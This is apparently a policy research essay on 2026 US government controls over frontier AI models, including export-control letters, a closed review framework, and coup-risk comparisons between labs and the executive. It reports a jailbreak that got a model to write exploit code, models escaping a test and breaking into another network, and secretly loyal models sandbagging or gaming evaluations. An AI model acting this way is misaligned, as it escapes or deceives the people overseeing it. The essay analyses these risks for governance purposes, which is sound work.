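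Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a method that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

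The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said the law required no such review.

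Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result because it wanted its product back. But it named the models, most of which its competitors or the government could test, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence to the contrary.

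Officials still had reasonable grounds for caution. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and the public version used the same underlying model. The company also conceded that somebody would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials had just learned of a narrow jailbreak and could not rule out that a broader one would soon follow. This would justify a short pause while they checked, but it does not explain why they gave the company no written evidence.

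More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best tools away from defenders.

### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used export-control law, which Congress had created for a different problem. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented because it restricted people's use of a model rather than the transfer of a technology.

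The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export", but only if the company has "released" the technology to that person.

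A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department's earlier guidance says that potential access to a technology is not a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. According to the essay, calling a conversation with a model a release is therefore a considerable stretch. If such a conversation is not a release, the department lacked the authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

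The best counterargument is based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this, so the government could argue that access to a model gives away the technology. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

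The letter was also broader than one of the regulations Lutnick cited. That regulation covers military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries that includes Russia and China, but he applied the restriction to foreign nationals from all countries, including US allies.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later. By then the controls had kept both models from the public for most of June. This shows that a doubtful legal basis may matter little when a company has to comply at once.

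### 26 June: approved customers for two companies

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a new letter. The list contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

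A cabinet secretary acted as gatekeeper, approving a list of users and keeping the power to remove any of them. Semafor also reported that US officials had an ordinary security reason for their interest in the names, because they had worried that one existing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. European officials and other allies complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

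On the same day, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, which it had planned to launch openly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was instead starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had received access through Amazon's cloud service.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over which partners could use the model. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. A company that waits for approval gives up a decision it would keep, at least formally, if it only informed officials. It is unclear from the public record whether officials rejected any partner.

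The case is revealing because the government had little formal power over the release. It had not sent OpenAI a public export-control order, and officials had not finished the voluntary framework. OpenAI also judged that the model had not reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

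OpenAI complied anyway, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It said the limited preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks. The company may have agreed with some of the government's concerns, since it described the model as a large step up in capability and had prepared a phased release. But it was negotiating two weeks after the government's actions against Anthropic had shown what it could do to a company's newest product.

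### 30 June and early July: release, with conditions

The Commerce Department lifted all its controls on the two Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
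- report malicious activity to the government

He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The dispute was about one jailbreak, but it left Anthropic with continuing obligations that covered models it had not yet built.

Anthropic separately offered the government more cooperation than before. It promised earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work beside government testers, supply computing power for their research, and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of cooperation, so the June dispute did not cause all of them.

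Lutnick's description of the process suggests that companies do not decide on releases alone. In a post on X quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

GPT-5.6 followed a similar course without a formal order. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that approval came after further testing and meetings between the company and officials. OpenAI then released the model to the public roughly two weeks after the preview began.

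### July: the clearinghouse

The June order directed the Treasury Secretary to set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute fixes. Such a clearinghouse is useful when AI finds flaws faster than programmers can fix them, because without one, several teams may scan the same code while nobody fixes the most dangerous flaw. The order gave the clearinghouse no role in choosing who could use a model.

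The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Quartz (2026), also relying on CNBC, described a programme called "Gold Eagle", under which companies would need the government's agreement before bringing partners into a launch. Such a rule would give officials control over who joins Glasswing and Daybreak.

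A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' AI releases, telling CNBC that developers cooperate by choice. The official said that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC's sources were anonymous, and the many later articles about Gold Eagle mostly repeat its report, so they add little independent support. The claim is still plausible after the events of 26 June. If accurate, it would mean the government's role had clearly expanded beyond the order, which lets a developer collaborate with the government on choosing partners but does not give officials a veto.

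That same month, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward. Kessler, who had helped to restrict Anthropic's models, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. He was thus presenting export controls as the alternative to taking part voluntarily.

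### August: a framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with these three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

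The White House does not plan to publish the framework. The June order classifies the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

What outsiders know about the contents comes mainly from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described the following arrangements:

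- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
- Several officials take part in the review, so no single office controls it.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, rather than early versions.

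Some of these arrangements would reduce the risk of misuse. For example, a log could show that a president's political staff had used a model during the review. But a log would help check the executive only if someone outside the executive could read it, and the reports do not say who can.

The request for nearly finished models limits what the government learns about lab insiders, because a review just before release would begin after most of a company's internal use had happened. The government would get access before the public, but it could still be well after the company's own staff.

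Keeping a hacking test secret makes sense because an adversary who knew exactly what it measured could learn which abilities the testers considered dangerous, and a developer could train its model to pass. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners or the name of the official who makes the final decision. Foreign governments didn't know whether they could qualify as partners, and smaller American developers that the White House had not invited couldn't read rules that might affect their next model.

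### September to December: the framework in use

OpenAI's next major launch suggests that staged release is becoming normal. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's critical threshold for hacking. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and other paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already delayed the model to do more safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the early stage was meant to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities first. A careful company could have chosen such a launch without any government request, so officials may not always be the cause of staged releases.

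Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of critics from both left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The administration had shown it mainly to large companies and had largely left out open-source developers. Large companies that know the rules can plan their next releases around them, which smaller competitors can only do by guessing.

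On 30 September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a further agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitments concern how the companies supervise themselves and are not legally enforceable, but unlike the August framework, they at least address the danger from lab insiders.

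*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, argues that the public should not have to accept powerful AI by trusting institutions without verifiable evidence. By early December there was no public sign that the White House had released the text or a list of trusted partners.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

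The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system". It accepts that no single step created one, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The White House responds that participation is voluntary and that companies control their own releases.

A licence is permission that someone needs to do something lawfully. By that definition, the government imposed licensing on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence, and disobeying carried legal penalties. The requirement covered only foreign nationals, but it effectively banned general release because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. The White House official's July statement that decisions "rest entirely with the companies" is therefore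 wrong about June, even if it accurately describes the policy afterwards.

No public order made it unlawful for OpenAI to go ahead with GPT-5.6, so the restrictions on the model were not licensing in this sense. They resembled licensing in practice, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and launched broadly after officials reportedly agreed. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the wider system "soft compliance" because it is voluntary in name but leaves a company no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

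The question has no public answer for the August framework. The answer would depend on whether a company can leave during the review, whether officials can reject a proposed partner, and what happens if there is still disagreement when the 30 days end.

An informal approval system may be a weaker check on officials than formal licensing. A licensing statute would normally set criteria and deadlines and let rejected applicants appeal. A company that agrees to an informal request receives no decision it could challenge. This may be why Anthropic, which opposed the June directive, also says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

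### How far the case supports the fear of concentrated power

The case is good evidence that officials can gain discretion over frontier models quickly and without a new statute. On 2 June, the president promised that his order would not authorise mandatory licensing. By the end of June, a cabinet secretary had approved a list of users for one company's model, and another company had told the government who would use its model. Officials needed only an existing export law, a private letter and a company that preferred to cooperate.

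Published accounts of the events of 2026 offer little evidence that anyone has used a frontier model to take or keep power. They do not show officials using a model against political opponents, giving an ally early access or demanding political changes in exchange for approval. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

Real cyber risk explains most of what happened. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators who criticised the process accepted that the administration may have been responding to genuine security concerns. They also described a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. The government eased its controls on Anthropic as talks progressed and removed them in under three weeks, which it would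 have had less reason to do if it had wanted to keep the models for itself.

The executive branch was also divided. The Commerce Department approved Mythos 5 for government agencies in June, but in September the Pentagon, which had its own dispute with Anthropic, reaffirmed a ban on Mythos. A president who planned to use the model against other institutions would presumably have wanted the armed forces to have it.

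However, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in an open system. Favouritism would appear in the list of partners, the names that officials rejected, or records of how they used a model during the review, and the public has none of these for the August framework. Much of what is known about June comes from Lutnick's letters, which journalists obtained, and from the companies' public objections. A company content with its treatment would have had little reason to reveal anything.

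### The kinds of access that the government gained

The government's gains were uneven across the four kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the government gained | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | New agreements with three developers; tests of Fable 5's safeguards; a route to 30 days of early access | What the classified test measures, and what happens when a model does badly |
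| Using | Approval for some agencies to use Mythos 5 | Which offices use it and for what; whether staff may use a model for other work during a review |
| Gatekeeping | A list of approved Mythos 5 users; influence over the GPT-5.6 preview; a formal role in choosing partners | The criteria, the current partners, and whether officials have a veto |
| Altering | A stronger filter on Fable 5, which Anthropic built while working with officials | Whether officials have asked any company for other changes |

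The government's control over who could use the most powerful models grew more than its testing of models or its own access to them. Testing had existed for nearly two years, and some agencies would probably have bought access to new models anyway. Before June, though, the companies decided who could use their most powerful models.

The government gained the least control over the models themselves. The change to Fable 5 was to a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. This change is very different from planting a secret loyalty in the model. Anthropic trained the classifier, and nothing in the public record suggests that officials received Fable 5's weights or retrained it.

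The largest gap in the public record is what the government may do with a model during its early access. The June order requires this access to be subject to appropriate "use" requirements, but leaves those requirements to the framework. They might allow officials only to test the model, or they might let an intelligence agency use it for its own operations before the companies and institutions that could be affected have anything comparable. Officials could publish the permitted uses, and the offices allowed to make them, without revealing anything about the classified test.

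## Comparing the risk with leaving capability in the labs

If a government declined access to the strongest models, they would remain with lab insiders, who could try to seize power themselves. Giving the executive the same models could lower or raise the total risk, depending largely on what each group already has and on whether the two would check each other or cooperate.

### Six differences between lab insiders and the executive

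| | Lab insiders | Executive branch |
|---|---|---|
| Force already held | None | Armed forces and police |
| Legal authority | Ownership of the model and rights under contracts | Power to give orders, enforce laws and declare emergencies |
| Public accountability | Mostly to boards, investors and regulators | To voters, legislators and courts |
| Ability to hide what they do | High, because they see a model first and keep its training records | High in national security work, lower elsewhere |
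| Rivals with similar models | A few other companies | None at home with comparable powers |
| Ease of removal | Quick, if the board is independent | Slow between elections |

The biggest difference between the state and the labs is force. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, said in an August 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and other suppliers to conspire with it. Companies have occasionally helped to overthrow governments, as a fruit company did in the original "banana republic", but these were usually rich US firms operating in very poor countries.

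Davidson expects AI to weaken both protections, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and only one to three companies may have the best models. Even so, a company's general-purpose model probably wouldn't control an army directly. It would help design hundreds of specialised systems, which contractors and military security staff would inspect. Davidson doesn't know whether a company could keep a hidden way into all of them.

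Legal authority lets the executive act openly. A president can argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, but a company's chief executive would have to hide that an AI system was built to obey them, and somebody might discover this five years later by running a new test on the stored weights.

Lab insiders find it easier than officials do to conceal what a model can do. Forethought warns that they could even tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. A company's own staff can also miss problems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Officials' advantage is that they can classify information. RUSI describes how treating a technology as a security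 threat reduces the number of people who make decisions about it and exempts them from the usual expectations of disclosure.

Competition restrains companies more than it restrains a government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Davidson thinks even two would help a great deal, because each could check the other's models for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's model control a robot and another company's model shut it down.

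A company's board can dismiss its chief executive in a day, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. The government can also stop a company, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving a government letter. Nobody can cut off the executive branch's access to frontier AI that quickly unless a law gives them the means.

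### How likely Davidson thinks each kind of coup is

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He did not say how much of that risk came from companies and how much from the executive branch.

He started from conditions he thought fairly likely, including a very small number of companies building superintelligent AI and few effective checks on their chief executives. He then considered whether a company leader would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, and whether the plan would work. He gave two such steps a chance of roughly 40% each, which multiply to about 16%, and doubts about the earlier conditions would lower that figure. As he talked, he wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive and the two risks add up.

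His other judgements were comparative:

- Countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, face the greatest danger. Their leaders have completed half or more of the steps towards an executive coup.
- Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Executive coups are also rare, but Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances and Venezuela's slide into authoritarian rule made him take them more seriously even without AI.
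- A company coup is more speculative because there is little precedent for one. The technical obstacles are also higher, since the company has to keep its models' loyalty secret.

These are one researcher's guesses, but his reasons are directly relevant to state access. Davidson said companies have exclusive access to their models by default, while the executive would have to intervene substantially in a model's development to get it. A badly written state-access rule could make that intervention routine, removing an obstacle his comparison relied on.

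A drafter who keeps the best models away from the president still has to worry about what the armed forces buy. Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup with loyal military robots alone, and would not need a brilliant AI strategist because the strategy is obvious. He is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or government.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a reason for optimism about companies. A chief executive who can plant a secret loyalty in a model knows that models can hide their goals, and should worry that this one is hiding goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could train the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping more sophisticated tests for itself, and so still have reason to trust it. But he agreed that leaders who feared a misaligned model would hesitate to rush it into the armed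 forces, which a coup would probably require.

### The case for leaving the models with the companies

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has repeatedly warned about government control. In a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that "government monopolization of frontier AI" could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties. He added that he would say so whoever was president.

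Ball criticised the testing programme in the June executive order, which he expected intelligence agencies to run largely in secret. He feared that secret testing and restricted access could lead to a future in which the public does not know what the best models can do, while officials decide which abilities to restrict and how to use them. The order itself does not create a monopoly, since companies keep their models.

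Ball also thinks a small group of officials would make worse decisions, even if all of them were honest. When a new capability is public, millions of people work out how to deal with it, and their conclusions can reach legislators. He described the administration's approach as improvised by about 20 people, 15 of whom knew little about AI.

By then Ball had announced that he was joining OpenAI, which benefits from lighter government control. But he had made a similar argument in March in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. That essay, *Clawed*, was about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration accepted these terms in July 2025 but later demanded the right to "all lawful use" of the model. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon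 moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Ball says officials had used only for firms controlled by foreign adversaries.

The dispute shows how a company can obstruct the executive while it still controls the model. Officials who wanted to use the model in a prohibited way had to ask Anthropic, which could refuse in public. They would not have needed to ask if the government had its own unrestricted copy. According to press reports that Ball cites, the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's models and respected both limits.

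Ball does not think companies should set policy for the military. He accepts that the administration "has a point" about private limits on its operations, and says that the normal way to set such limits is to pass a law. He complains that Congress rarely does so, and argues that people should not assume government control is the same as democratic control.

This case supports the claim that the executive is dangerous much better than the claim that lab insiders are safe. Anthropic set its two limits itself and could drop them. Ball himself worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach valuations of $50 trillion, according to a summary of an interview by the podcast host Robert Wiblin. His preferred protection is to spread AI so widely that banks, universities and every industry have a stake in it. That is a good reason to release models to the public, but it doesn't address the risk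 from a model that only a company's senior staff can use.

### The case for state control

Nobody elected the people who run frontier companies, and outsiders have little power to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences for them if they fail to act. By that definition, most companies are under no outside control, because an independent evaluator can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything.

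The companies' leaders accept part of this argument. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of employees. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. But a company can withdraw its promise, and it may lose its lead if it slows down alone. A government can bind every company in its territory at once. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* goes further and presents some form of nationalisation as an appealing way to end the race between companies.

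Leaving capability in the labs is riskier if one company gets far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which AI progress suddenly accelerates and the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, decides what happens to the world next. The project would choose whether to share its power with political leaders or the public. The same reasoning would apply to a government project, except that a democratic government starts with legal duties to other institutions.

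The government's dependence on private companies is a further reason for state control. Just Security, a US legal publication, called Mythos a wake-up call about inadequate democratic control over frontier AI, because the government had become dependent on one company and exposed to its decisions. Security is another reason, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights.

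Even OpenAI has argued that such decisions cannot be left to "engineers or executives behind closed doors". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes government expansion, quotes this phrase in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* and objects that politicians will be tempted to impose their will on private industry.

Most of the case for state control supports a power to inspect companies and stop them. It gives a president's staff no reason to use the models for their own work. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier labs, a government body could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every release. A drafter could accept the whole case and still limit access to testers who have no other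 use for the model.

### Whether to have one centralised project

State control comes in degrees. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure of a company at the far end of a range that includes custody of models, authority over releases and controls on access. A single government-led project would be near that end, but could arise without nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts and to direct computing power to the project, leaving too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

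Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a project with several competing ones.

Merging Western companies' AI projects would end the race between them and might increase the US lead over China by pooling computing power. But China might merge its own projects in response and speed up. Competition also has some benefits for safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and want to appear more responsible than their rivals.

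A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and more government help. It would also attract more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to target. With several projects, a thief would need to break into only the least secure one, though the government could reduce that problem by imposing high security standards on all of them.

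A single project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models. It would probably also be closer to the executive than any one of several companies would be, because the president has limited attention to divide among them. That closeness would make the government and the project less independent of each other.

Legislators could try to preserve some competition by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. They could also bar the project from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a powerful project might ignore them, whereas rival companies have to compete to survive. Its best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but it says it is very uncertain about this.

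Davidson was somewhat more positive in the AXRP interview. He thought a centralised project designed to prevent coups could be safer than the situation in 2025, because so little constrained AI companies then. He expected several regulated projects to be safer still.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but describes what a careful design might include. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. The project would also prepare for an internal power grab. The board would restrain a president only if the president could not dismiss its members or ignore their decisions.

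### If lab insiders and the executive cooperate

An AI company and a president each have what the other lacks. The company could give the president's staff an unrestricted model and train military systems to obey them. The president could reward the company with contracts and classify the work, which would hide it from most legislators and from competitors. A company acting alone would have to deceive government testers, but that obstacle disappears if the testers' superiors are part of the plot.

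A ban on state access would not stop a willing company from secretly letting officials use its models. A formal access rule might expose such a deal if it brought in career testers who kept records. But it could also make a deal easier by giving executives and senior officials a legitimate reason to meet privately and exchange models that nobody else has.

Officials can also force a company to cooperate. jhallard's blog essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* reports that before the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms. Davidson expected companies to be in a weak position if the executive demanded models without safeguards.

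Ball thinks the government is unlikely to go as far as commandeering the companies' computing power. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the government and the companies need each other, and that the many institutions that rely on AI would resist. This mutual dependence could also be harmful, because it gives each side reasons to protect the other from scrutiny. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they may also rely on for operations, investments and taxes.

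The most useful protection against collusion is an uninvolved company with similar models. Anthropic's refusal had some effect because the government could not quietly make it change its terms. A single centralised project would remove this protection.

### Forethought's claim about a single actor

Forethought argues that the worst arrangement is for one actor to have sole access to a dangerous capability. It rates the coup risk in that case as very high and expects it to fall as more parties get access. But if everyone had the capability, terrorists and hostile states could use it too. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the most dangerous capabilities with a limited group that includes auditors, government testing bodies, the executive and the legislature, and having several parties monitor their use.

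Banning everyone from using a capability may not be safe either. If the safeguards are weak, the first person to get around them becomes the only one with access.

The claim rests on reasoning about how coups work, since nobody has data on AI-enabled ones. Davidson's account of ordinary coups gives it some support. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else already supports them. A group with a tenth of the army can succeed if the rest believe it has already won. Another institution with equally good AI might expose the bluff in time.

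But Forethought's claim does not show that giving the executive access always helps. When five companies have similar models, no single actor has exclusive access, and state access gives those capabilities to another actor that also commands an army. State access helps more when one company is far ahead of the rest. That benefit disappears if officials obtain a version that even the company's own staff cannot use, because the executive then has exclusive access.

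### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two risks combine. Suppose that over some fixed period, lab insiders and the executive each have a 2% chance of attempting a power grab. The risk from each is its chance of trying multiplied by its chance of succeeding if it tries.

| Who has the models | Lab attempt succeeds | Executive attempt succeeds | Risk from lab | Risk from executive | Total risk |
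|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs only | 10% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Labs and executive | 3% | 20% | 0.06% | 0.40% | 0.46% |
| Labs, executive and legislature | 3% | 8% | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.22% |

When the executive gets access, lab insiders become less likely to succeed in seizing power because officials can detect and counter what they do. But the executive becomes more likely to succeed because it has both the models and the army. In this example, the second effect is larger, so the total risk rises by about half. If the legislature also has access and can use it to resist the executive, the total risk falls below its original level.

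The break-even point is 12%. State access reduces the lab's chance of success by 7 percentage points, from 10% to 3%. The executive's chance can therefore rise by 7 points, from 5% to 12%, before the total exceeds 0.30%:

2% × (3% + 12%) = 0.30%

Legislative access is one way to keep the executive below 12%, but any safeguard with the same effect would also work. If both groups become more likely to try by the same factor, the break-even point stays the same. Davidson's 10% guess for the United States is more than 30 times the example's first total, but a higher overall risk would not by itself change which arrangement is safest.

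### Changes that reverse the result

The ranking is sensitive to several inputs. Each row below changes one number and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Value that reverses a result | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's chance of trying | 2% | Below about 0.9% | Access for the executive alone lowers the risk |
| Executive's chance of trying | 2% | Above about 4.7% | Access raises the risk even with the legislature included |
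| Lab's chance of success when only labs have the models | 10% | Above 18% | Access for the executive alone lowers the risk |
| Lab's chance of success when only labs have the models | 10% | Below 6% | Access raises the risk even with the legislature included |
| Lab's chance of success after state access | 3% | Above 7% | Access raises the risk even with the legislature included |

People who disagree about state access may therefore disagree about these inputs. Someone who thinks lab insiders are more than twice as likely as a president to attempt a power grab could reasonably support giving access to the executive alone. Someone who thinks a president is more than twice as likely as lab insiders to attempt one might reject even shared access.

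The example also assumes that better opportunities do not encourage more attempts. Forethought expects many would-be plotters to act only if they find themselves in a position to succeed. If shared access raised the executive's chance of trying from 2% to 3%, the total would return to 0.30% and the benefit would vanish. If being the only part of government with access to the models doubled the executive's chance of trying, to 4%, the total would be 0.86%. Lab insiders might become less likely to try, but even if they never tried, the total would fall by only 0.06 percentage points.

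The comparison also leaves out collusion between companies and officials. Shared access lowers the risk by only 0.08 percentage points relative to the labs-only arrangement. If closer contact between the two groups added a 0.2% chance of a joint attempt, and such an attempt succeeded 40% of the time, the risk would rise by 0.08 points, cancelling the improvement.

Leaks could have a similar effect, because each new holder gives thieves another place to steal the model. A foreign state or criminal group with a stolen copy might attempt a power grab of its own. More likely, it would use the copy for cyberattacks, a harm the example does not count. A drafter could therefore prefer an arrangement with a slightly higher coup risk if it made theft much less likely.

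The lab's chance of success after state access depends on how early officials see a model, and the August framework reportedly favours models that are close to release. If such late access reduced that chance only from 10% to 9%, the total risk would be 0.34% even with the legislature included, and shared access would be more dangerous than leaving the models with the labs.

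## Dividing access among executive agencies

In the invented example, state access reduced total risk only when something stopped a president from turning the models against other institutions. Drafters may first seek that protection within the executive branch by giving several agencies access, so that no single office controls a model or its test results. This would need no new institution, because several US agencies already test models together. The main weakness is that these agencies all answer to the same president.

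### What a second agency adds

Agencies with different missions notice different dangers. A weapons physicist can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous, but an NSA hacking expert probably can't. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI, set up a group called TRAINS to test models for national security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group's first members included the NSA, ten Energy Department laboratories, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

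A second agency can also show that the first is wrong or is slanting its results. After Trump signed the June order, some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo summarised. Duplication costs money, but when two teams have tested the same model, a false result is much easier to spot, and an official who wants to hide a result has to silence both teams.

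Each agency given access also adds people who could misuse or leak a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. A drafter could get much of the benefit at less risk by giving the second agency the test results and usage logs, and letting it run the model only when it doubts them.

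### One order can reach every agency

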